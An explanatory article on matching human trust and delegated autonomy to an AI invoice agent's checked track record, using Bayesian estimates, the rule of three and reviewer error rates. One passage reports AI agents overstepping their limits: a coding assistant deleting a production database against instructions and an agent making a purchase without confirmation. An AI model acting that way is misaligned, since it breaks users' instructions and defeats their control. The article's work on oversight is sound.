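# Calibrating trust in automated systems by their record under human checking, and reducing autonomy after failures

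## Trust, checking and delegated autonomy

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an automated system to how well it works. The idea comes from research on automation in settings such as aviation, shipping and process control, where operators had to decide when to leave a machine alone and when to step in. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as sending emails, changing files or preparing payments. In many workplaces a person checks some of what such a system produces. The results of those checks form a track record, which can inform how far people trust the system and how much they let it do on its own.

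### The invoice agent

A company might use an AI agent to process invoices from its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, identifies the supplier, extracts the amount and due date, picks an account code and prepares the payment. A human reviewer compares the agent's work with the original invoice and passes or fails it. Each pass or fail is a verdict. The agent's track record is the sequence of verdicts, together with what the reviewer checked, when, and how the reviewer chose what to check.

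Microsoft offers a Payables Agent that turns invoices received by email into draft purchase invoices. A person must review and approve every draft before it is posted to the company's accounts, and Microsoft does not let the agent post any documents itself.

In the example, the reviewer has checked 100 invoices and passed them all. The reviewer fails the next one, judging that the agent recorded the wrong total. What should the reviewer now believe about the agent, and what should the company still let it do?

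The right response to the failure depends largely on its cause. The agent may make rare mistakes on all kinds of invoices, and this may be the first one found. The invoice may have come from a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout, which would make the earlier passes less relevant to it. The vendor may have updated the agent's model last week. Or the reviewer may have missed a discount on the second page and wrongly marked the output as a failure. A failed verdict is only a person's judgement that an output is wrong. Passes can be mistaken too, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

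### Trust, reliance and reliability

People may mean several things by "trusting" the agent. Reliability is the probability that the system handles a given kind of case correctly. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. Reliance is what the person does, such as using the agent's figures or letting a payment go out.

The most influential definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research about trust both between people and in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A reviewer who reworks every invoice from scratch before payment has little exposure to the agent's mistakes and so needs little trust, but one who lets payments go out overnight needs more, because a mistake could lose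 money.

Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying on something. Lee and See preferred to define it as an attitude. They borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separated trust from use because workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation also affect whether people use it, and a researcher who defines trust as use will confuse these influences with trust.

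Recent data show that people often keep control of a task even when they trust an AI system. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 participants, all from engineering fields, to inspect an AI system's answers to questions about videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust and chose a policy for a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. Across 392 trials, they chose verification 58.7% of the time and full delegation only 12.2%. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. Yet participants kept control in 79.3% of the trials with high trust.

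These choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants, so the proportions may not hold in an accounts department. Participants also became gradually more willing to delegate from task to task, while their trust showed no matching trend. This is relevant to any long-running arrangement, but Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because either growing familiarity or fatigue could explain it.

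People who are short of time or expertise may also rely on a system they doubt. This was rare among the Milan participants, who combined low trust with full delegation in three of 392 trials, but the study put them under no time pressure. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty significantly affected reliance on AI systems, but not trust in them.

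*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a sorting game designed to study trust, reliance and capability together. Players choose how much of the work to give an automated partner that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and they report their trust in it after every 20 pieces. The researchers published the design before they had results, but it shows how the three measures can differ. A player might report very little trust in a partner that can handle only 20% of the pieces, yet still give it half of them.

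The definition of reliability refers to cases "of a given kind" because an agent's failures may be concentrated in certain kinds of case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Suppose 1% of a company's invoices are in foreign currencies. One agent gets all of those wrong and the rest right, while another gets a random 1% of all invoices wrong. Both are right 99% of the time. The company can avoid the first agent's errors by sending foreign-currency invoices to a person, but no such rule will catch the random errors.

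Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its failures, and how bad those failures are. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A company that switches to a more capable model therefore has no guarantee that its invoice agent has become more reliable.

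### How trust can fit a system

Lee and See described three properties of trust that matches a system well.

- **Calibration** is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the system can do. A reviewer who expects about one error in 100 invoices, from an agent that makes about one in 100, has calibrated trust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A reviewer who feels much the same about an agent that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time has poor resolution.
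- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A reviewer might trust the agent to read amounts but not to spot duplicate invoices (functional specificity), and might become more careful in the week after a software update (temporal specificity).

After a failed verdict, the reviewer has to decide how widely the failure applies. If the agent missed a duplicate, that is some evidence about how it handles duplicates, but perhaps very little about how it reads dates.

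The evidence is mixed on whether people adjust their trust in an AI system to each task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. The students' trust varied with the task. It fell most sharply, to an average of 3.10 out of 5, when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. This was also the task on which they most wanted the agent to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people carried some of their beliefs about a system's accuracy from one task to the next. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants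 whose accuracy estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the system's accuracy had changed.

The two findings may be compatible. The students were reacting largely to the fact that nobody can take back a sent email, which concerns consequences more than competence. Biswas and colleagues asked specifically about accuracy, and participants starting a new task could judge it only from their experience with the old one. People may well notice differences in stakes and still carry their impressions of competence from one kind of work to another.

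Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that research on automation counts trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A reviewer who trusts an agent because its drafts look tidy might happen to trust it the right amount, but would trust it just as much if the agent got worse and the drafts stayed tidy.

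Calibration is hard to measure because counting how often people follow a system's advice does not show whether they followed it when it was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore looked for studies with objective measures of whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They kept 22 studies out of 729 search results, and 20 of those used novices as participants. This evidence therefore covers few experienced reviewers, such as people who have processed invoices for years.

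### What overtrust and undertrust cost

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, meaning unwarranted reliance on the system, and undertrust to disuse, meaning rejection of a system that would have helped.

Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control before their Airbus A320 crashed. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Rabanser and colleagues cite recent cases involving AI agents, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database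 despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The harm from undertrust is less dramatic but easy to calculate. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and each check takes three minutes, so checking them all takes 50 hours. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it makes about ten errors a month, and a reviewer who catches them all spends five hours per error. At 99.9% it makes about one error, and finding it takes the full 50 hours. That may still be worthwhile if the error is a large payment to a fraudster, but it is hard to justify for a misfiled stationery bill.

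Better-calibrated trust does not always produce better results. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes conflicting findings and draws on work by Chiou and Lee to explain them. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the machine helps little, because the person who takes over will also get those cases wrong. Relying on a system that performs worse than a person can also make sense if this frees the person for something more important.

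### Levels of delegated autonomy

Delegated autonomy is what a system may do without prior human approval and how often someone checks its work. For the invoice agent, this ranges from making suggestions to paying invoices that nobody checks.

| Level | What the agent does | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Proposes a supplier, amount and account code | Decides each entry and makes the payment |
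| Acts after approval | Prepares the whole payment, then waits | Approves or rejects every payment before it goes out |
| Acts with sampled checks | Pays invoices by itself | Verifies a share of them, such as one in ten |
| Acts unchecked | Pays invoices by itself | Verifies none; errors surface through suppliers or auditors, if at all |

The checking rate is the share of outputs that a person verifies. A company can raise or lower it without changing the agent's level of autonomy.

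Scales like this go back to the ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from those levels to the ones now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a much weaker agent can run alone on simple, well-defined work.

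Cutting autonomy after a failure is practical because the company sets it separately from the agent's reliability and the reviewer's trust. The company cannot quickly make its agent more reliable, and it has limited control over how the reviewer feels, but it can immediately require approval for every payment again. It can also set different levels of autonomy for different actions. Microsoft, for instance, identifies creating a new vendor and converting a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions for its agent.

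An agent's formal autonomy level may overstate how much people actually check its work. Feng and colleagues warn that people whose job is to approve an agent's actions can lose interest and begin to rubber-stamp them. The level also affects how quickly the track record grows. A reviewer who checks one invoice in ten produces a tenth as many verdicts from the same month's work as one who must approve every payment, so the company learns more slowly about an agent it has given more freedom.

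### Justified belief and actual belief

Suppose the reviewer, shaken by the failed verdict, goes back to checking every invoice. The usual standard for judging whether the evidence supports so strong a response is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Whether reviewers typically respond this way is a separate question about psychology that only observation can settle.

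Trust and checking are easy to confuse, because people with very different beliefs about an agent can check it equally closely. One reviewer may return to full checking after misreading the agent's record and wrongly concluding that it is now unreliable. Another may read the record correctly and think the agent almost as good as before, but still return to full checking because a wrong payment would be too expensive to risk.

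Biswas and colleagues compared participants' estimates of the system's accuracy with what Bayes' rule implied. Across 7,200 trials, the estimates moved in the right direction but at only about half the rate the rule prescribed. Participants' decisions to accept the system's output or work independently depended mainly on these estimates. If reviewers behave the same way, mistaken beliefs about the agent will affect how much they let it do.

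## Estimating reliability from checked results

Bayes' rule determines what the reviewer should believe about the agent's error rate after 100 passes, or after a failure. It combines the reviewer's earlier beliefs about that rate with the probability of the verdicts at each possible rate. The simplest version assumes that every verdict is correct, that the agent doesn't change, and that the results of the checks are independent of each other at any given error rate.

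### Adding verdicts to a prior

Let p be the agent's error rate, so its reliability is 1 − p. The reviewer does not know p, but can describe how plausible each value seems before the checks (the prior) and after them (the posterior). The standard calculation, the Beta-Binomial update, has four steps.

1. At an error rate of p, each failed verdict has probability p and each pass has probability 1 − p. A particular sequence of n verdicts with r failures therefore has probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Counting all the orders in which the failures could fall turns this into the binomial distribution, but the count is the same for every p and does not affect the result.
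2. The reviewer describes the prior with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. The curve's height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). The reviewer chooses a and b.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the verdicts. The exponents add up, giving a curve proportional to pᵃ⁺ʳ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʳ⁻¹. This is another Beta distribution, with a + r in place of a, and b + n − r in place of b.
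4. The mean of the new curve, (a + r)/(a + b + n), is the probability that the agent gets the next invoice wrong.

Each failure adds one to *a*, and each pass adds one to *b*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that starting from a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases.

A reviewer who finds every error rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible has a uniform prior, which is the Beta distribution with a = b = 1. After r errors in n checked invoices, the probability of an error on the next invoice is then (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Textbooks usually state it as the probability of another success after n successes in n trials, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

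With 100 passes and no failures, the agent's expected error rate is 1/102, or about 1.0%. With 99 passes and one failure, it doubles to 2/102, or about 2.0%.

The reviewer may also want to know how high the agent's error rate p could plausibly be. The posterior probability that p is below the 95% upper bound is 95%. After 100 passes, the probability that p exceeds some value x is (1 − x)¹⁰¹, which falls to 5% when x is about 2.9%. After 99 passes and one failure, it is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰(1 + 100x), which falls to 5% at about 4.6%. In the original example, the failure came after 100 passes, but the results are nearly the same, with an expected error rate of 1.9% and a bound of 4.6%.

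This model uses only the totals, so a failure on the first invoice counts as much as one on the hundredth. That would be a mistake if the vendor had updated the agent in between.

### Records without a failure

A system that passes every check may still have a nonzero error rate. By the rule of three, if n independent checks find no failures, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 passes, the limit is about 3%. At an error rate of p, n passes in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely.

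Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. After 50 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

"95% confidence" means something different for the rule of three than for the Bayesian bound. The rule of three comes from classical statistics, which does not assign probabilities to error rates. Here, 95% confidence means that if the error rate were above 3%, the chance of 100 passes in a row would have been less than 5%. The Bayesian bound gives a probability for the error rate itself, but it depends on a prior. With a uniform prior the two bounds nearly coincide, since the Bayesian one is about 3/(n + 1) rather than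 3/n.

Winkler and colleagues discuss a medical example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand used when they presented the rule in 1983. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The clean record is therefore poor evidence that the new agent is safer. If it were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

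### Claims that outrun the record

The rule of three also shows how long a clean record must be to support a given claim. The table applies it to the invoice company, again assuming 1,000 invoices a month and three minutes per check.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Passes needed, with no failures | Reviewer's time | Duration if every invoice is checked | Duration if one in ten is checked |
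|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours | 9 days | 3 months |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours | 2.5 years | 25 years |

The most dangerous systems need to be more reliable than checked results can realistically demonstrate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a limit this strict leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

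If a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing, then for an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a failure-free period of any length gives only even odds of another equally long. Engineers would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

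If an agent's first n checked invoices were all correct, the probability that the next m will also all be correct is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), assuming a uniform prior on its accuracy. After 100 correct invoices, the agent has about a 50% chance of getting the next 100 all right and a 9% chance of processing the next 1,000, a month's work, without an error.

An agent known to have an error rate of exactly 1% would have only a 37% chance of getting 100 invoices right. The figures above are higher because 1% is only the expected rate, and much of the chance of a long clean run comes from the possibility that the agent's true error rate is far below that. For this reason, Winkler and colleagues recommend using the posterior mean to predict the next case but the whole distribution to predict many cases.

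Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence, such as the past success of the method used to build the system, could close the gap. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its ten earlier projects, the rule of succession gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again. The remaining 8% chance that it will fall short makes this record a weak basis for a claim about one-in-a-billion events. Adding a long failure-free test helps only modestly. In another of their examples, engineers want even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, they must essentially believe before testing that the system has even odds of running that long.

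In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that the paper had set a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, which is how some later writers had read it. The reliability that testing can support depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing its owners can afford. An accounts department can afford enough checking to show that its agent errs less than once in 100 invoices, and perhaps less than once in 1,000. It would struggle to show much more than that by checking alone.

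### How much the prior matters

People with quite different priors end up with similar estimates after a long record with plenty of failures, but their estimates can differ more when the record has few or no failures. The table shows the invoice agent's expected error rate after each record under three priors, with the 95% upper bound in brackets.

| Prior | After 100 passes | After 99 passes and one failure |
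|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% (2.9%) | 2.0% (4.6%) |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5% (1.9%) | 1.5% (3.8%) |
| Equivalent to two errors in 200 earlier invoices, Beta(2, 198) | 0.7% (1.6%) | 1.0% (2.1%) |

After 100 passes with no failures, the expected error rate is about twice as high under the uniform prior as under the Jeffreys prior, though statisticians often use both because they seem to assume very little. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when there have been no failures. They also note that both priors give a 50% chance that the error rate is above one half. Hardly anyone would believe that of a new contrast agent, or of an invoice agent that a company had chosen to buy.

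They recommend using prior knowledge. In the contrast agent example, one might expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. A Beta distribution that fits these judgements carries about as much information as 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

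An informative prior is only as good as the knowledge behind it. The prior in the third row of the table would be reasonable if the company had run a pilot on 200 of its own invoices and found two errors. If the 200 invoices came from the vendor's demonstration, the same prior would be far too optimistic, because the vendor may have chosen invoices that the agent handles well.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

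An assessor may have good reason to believe something about a system without being able to specify a full prior distribution. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient distribution adds assumptions the evidence does not justify, and that these assumptions can largely determine the answer when there are few or no failures. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only partial prior knowledge and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

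In their version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor might be 90% confident that an agent makes no more than one error in 1,000 invoices. The assessor also states the lowest failure rate that any such system could achieve. For cars, they set this at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can fail however good the software is. The aim is to support the claim that the failure rate is below a less demanding limit u, such as one error in 100.

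Infinitely many priors fit those statements. Each gives a posterior confidence in the claim after a given record, and the method reports the lowest. Zhao and colleagues prove that a prior with only two possible failure rates always achieves this minimum. It puts probability θ on a rate that meets the goal and 1 − θ on a rate that breaks the limit.

For a record with no failures, the two rates are ε itself and a value only just above u. Among the rates that meet the goal, ε makes a clean record least probable, so the claim gains as little support as possible. Among the rates that break the limit, one barely above u makes a clean record most probable, so the bad possibility is as hard as possible to rule out. The worst prior puts nothing between ε and u, because any probability there would count in favour of the claim. After n failure-free trials, the lowest possible confidence is

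θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − u)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to driverless cars and compared their results with a widely cited RAND Corporation study. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The RAND study's classical analysis requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian analysis assumes that the manufacturer aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles are enough. With 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. All three figures assume no fatalities during the test, and even one would raise the requirement sharply.

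The difference between 69 and 476 million is easier to see in terms of odds. 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The assessor with the strong prior starts at 9 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. The assessor with the weak prior starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171.

Although the method is designed to be conservative, it can require fewer miles than the classical one. The reduction comes entirely from the prior, which must rest on evidence from before the road test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest a possible source of such evidence in a longer account, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A car may have a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. They can then ask how often similar systems that passed similar verification turned out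 to be free of safety faults. But according to the 2019 paper, justifying a prior strong enough for the levels of safety people now want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

The requirements are much easier to meet for ordinary office work. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its agent makes fewer than one error in 100 invoices. If the company is already 90% confident that the agent makes no more than one in 1,000, the formula requires 83 passes. If it is only 10% confident, the formula requires 569. The classical analysis requires 299. No number of passes can support a claim stricter than the goal of one in 1,000, because the company has stated no belief about lower error rates and, under the worst prior, the agent's error rate could be exactly at that goal.

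Zhao and colleagues show in the 2020 paper that the worst prior for a confidence bound is not generally the worst for an expected failure rate, and that substituting one for the other leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose the same company, with its 90% prior confidence, has seen only ten passes. The prior that is worst for the one-in-100 claim gives an expected error rate of about 0.2%. A prior that instead puts the remaining 10% on an error rate of about 9.5% is just as consistent with the company's stated beliefs but gives an expected rate of nearly 0.5%.

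Winkler and two colleagues faced a similar problem when a newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a cautiously high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of a disorder. Using that estimate, they calculated a chance of less than 2% that the baby had the disorder. When they used a prior informed by medical experts and took the posterior mean as the false-positive rate, the chance was about 5%. They argue that analysts should report their full uncertainty candidly instead of building caution into each input.

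### When verdicts come in clusters

These calculations treat each verdict as independent evidence. Suppose the 100 checked invoices came from ten suppliers, ten from each, and that the agent reads a given supplier's layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. Once the reviewer has checked one invoice from a supplier, the other nine add no information. The record then amounts to ten independent results, and the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 24% on the share of suppliers whose invoices the agent gets wrong. Treating all 100 verdicts as independent would have given 2.9%.

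Real systems usually fall somewhere between complete independence and complete repetition. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. An aircraft's control system may meet a series of difficult inputs in bad weather, or one failure may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. Similarly, an invoice agent that saved the wrong bank details for a supplier might repeat the error on every later payment.

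They model this with the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability, λ, that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals x, the results are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures bunch together, and so do successes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of invoices wrong. With independent errors, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks in a row. If half of its errors are immediately followed by another, the chance is 60%. If every error is followed by another, all the results match the first, and the chance is 99%. More clustering therefore makes it easier for a mediocre agent to build up a clean record.

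If test results are perfectly correlated, extra tests add no evidence of reliability. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider a nuclear power plant safety system that must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. With perfect correlation, a system slightly worse than this limit still has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether engineers run ten tests or ten million.

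An assessor usually does not know whether the results are correlated, so Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to include a prior probability that they are. In the worst case, confidence rises as the passes accumulate and then falls towards zero. A long clean run could mean that the system is very reliable, or that it is not reliable enough and the results are strongly correlated. Even a very reliable system should fail eventually, so an extremely long run is evidence against the first explanation, but not against the second if the correlation is perfect.

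This decline occurs under the most pessimistic prior that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, so not every sensible reviewer should grow more worried with each pass. But even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one example, a system has passed 100,000 tests, and the assessor believes that its failure rate might be as low as one in 100,000 but not zero. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the rate is below about one in 21,000. A prior probability of 0.35% that the results are positively correlated raises this bound to one in ten.

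Assuming that results are independent does less harm early in a test, or when the assessor has strong grounds for ruling out positive correlation. It also does less harm if the system might be free of faults, since a perfect system would produce a clean run of any length. A few isolated failures can even help if many passes follow them and the assessor's prior confidence in the system is strong enough, because perfectly correlated results could not include both passes and failures.

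The simplest protection for the invoice company is to check a random sample of all the invoices the agent processes. If a supplier's layout causes errors, its invoices will then make up about the same share of the sample as of the company's work. The first 100 invoices on a Monday morning, by contrast, might all come from one supplier's large batch.

Even a random sample may contain very few cases of a particular kind. If foreign-currency invoices again make up 1% of the total, a sample of 100 will contain about one. If a reviewer starts with a uniform prior for the error rate on these invoices alone, and the agent gets one right, the expected error rate is 33% and the 95% upper bound is 78%. The agent's success with other invoices may justify a prior with a lower expected error rate, but only if the two kinds of work are similar. Otherwise the reviewer needs to check more foreign-currency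 invoices than a random sample would contain.

Random selection and larger samples cannot correct errors in the checking itself. A reviewer who never looks at the second page of an invoice will pass every mistake the agent makes there, however many invoices the company selects for checking. Salako and Zhao include undetected failures among the possible reasons for a misleadingly clean record. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about whether the test could recognise a failure more important.

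## How reliable the human check itself is

The calculations so far assumed every verdict is correct. But reviewers miss some errors and fail some correct work, so the share of work they fail can differ considerably from the agent's error rate.

### The reviewer as an imperfect test

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and their two standard measures also suit a reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches. Specificity is the share of correct work that the reviewer passes. Suppose the invoice agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. On average, 10,000 checks would give these results:

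| | Reviewer fails it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was wrong | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Agent was right | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 635 | 9,365 | 10,000 |

The reviewer fails 6.35% of the invoices, which is more than the agent gets wrong. Only about 55% of the failed invoices are actually wrong. About 1.6% of the passed invoices are also wrong, and the company pays them.

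False alarms are this common because correct invoices outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The imbalance grows as the agent improves, so if the agent's error rate were 1% and the reviewer performed as before, only 19% of failed verdicts would be real errors. A company that cut the agent's autonomy after every failed verdict would then mostly be responding to its reviewer's mistakes.

Missed errors also weaken a clean record. By the rule of three, 100 passes in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, but that bound covers only errors the reviewer would catch. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the bound on all errors is about 4.3%, and if the reviewer catches 30%, it is 10%.

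A long run of passes is also evidence about the reviewer. A reviewer with a specificity of 97%, who wrongly flags 3% of correct invoices, would have only a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row even if the agent had made no mistakes. The reviewer who did so in the original example probably has a false alarm rate below 3%. That reviewer may be very accurate or may barely be looking, and we can't tell which from the passes alone.

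### Correcting the failure rate

A company that knows its reviewer's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share of failed verdicts to the agent's error rate. Let π be the true error rate, f the share of outputs that the reviewer fails, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Failed verdicts come from real errors that the reviewer catches and from correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly fails:

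f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0635 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0335 / 0.67, which recovers the 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way for AI models that grade other models' output.

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases where it knows the right answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this and how to include the uncertainty of these estimates in the final confidence interval. That uncertainty can be large. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 known errors, the best estimate of sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The corrected error rate could then range from 3.9% to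 7.8%, even if the other figures were exact.

When errors are rare, small mistakes in estimating specificity matter even more. The same 6.35% rate of failed verdicts would imply an error rate of 2.1% if the reviewer's specificity were 95% instead of 97%, and 7.8% if it were 99%. The company can largely avoid this problem by carefully rechecking every failed verdict. In the example, that would leave 350 confirmed errors in 10,000 invoices, or 3.5%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 70% gives 5% again.

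The correction can also break down. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If a reviewer rejects 10% of wrong invoices and 10% of correct ones, the sum is exactly 1 and the verdicts contain no information about the agent. The formula can also give a negative error rate when the reviewer rejects fewer outputs than the assumed false alarms alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, and notes that the method assumes the same sensitivity and specificity for every case. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no failures in a batch of an agent's work where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction could recover those defects from a count of zero.

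### Automation bias and complacency

A reviewer's sensitivity depends partly on how the system has performed and how it presents its work. Automation bias and complacency (monitoring the system too little) can both lower that sensitivity.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures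 than the others did. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant.

A reviewer who checks invoices while answering email is therefore at greater risk of complacency than one who only checks invoices. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and likewise linked complacency to competing tasks. They found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

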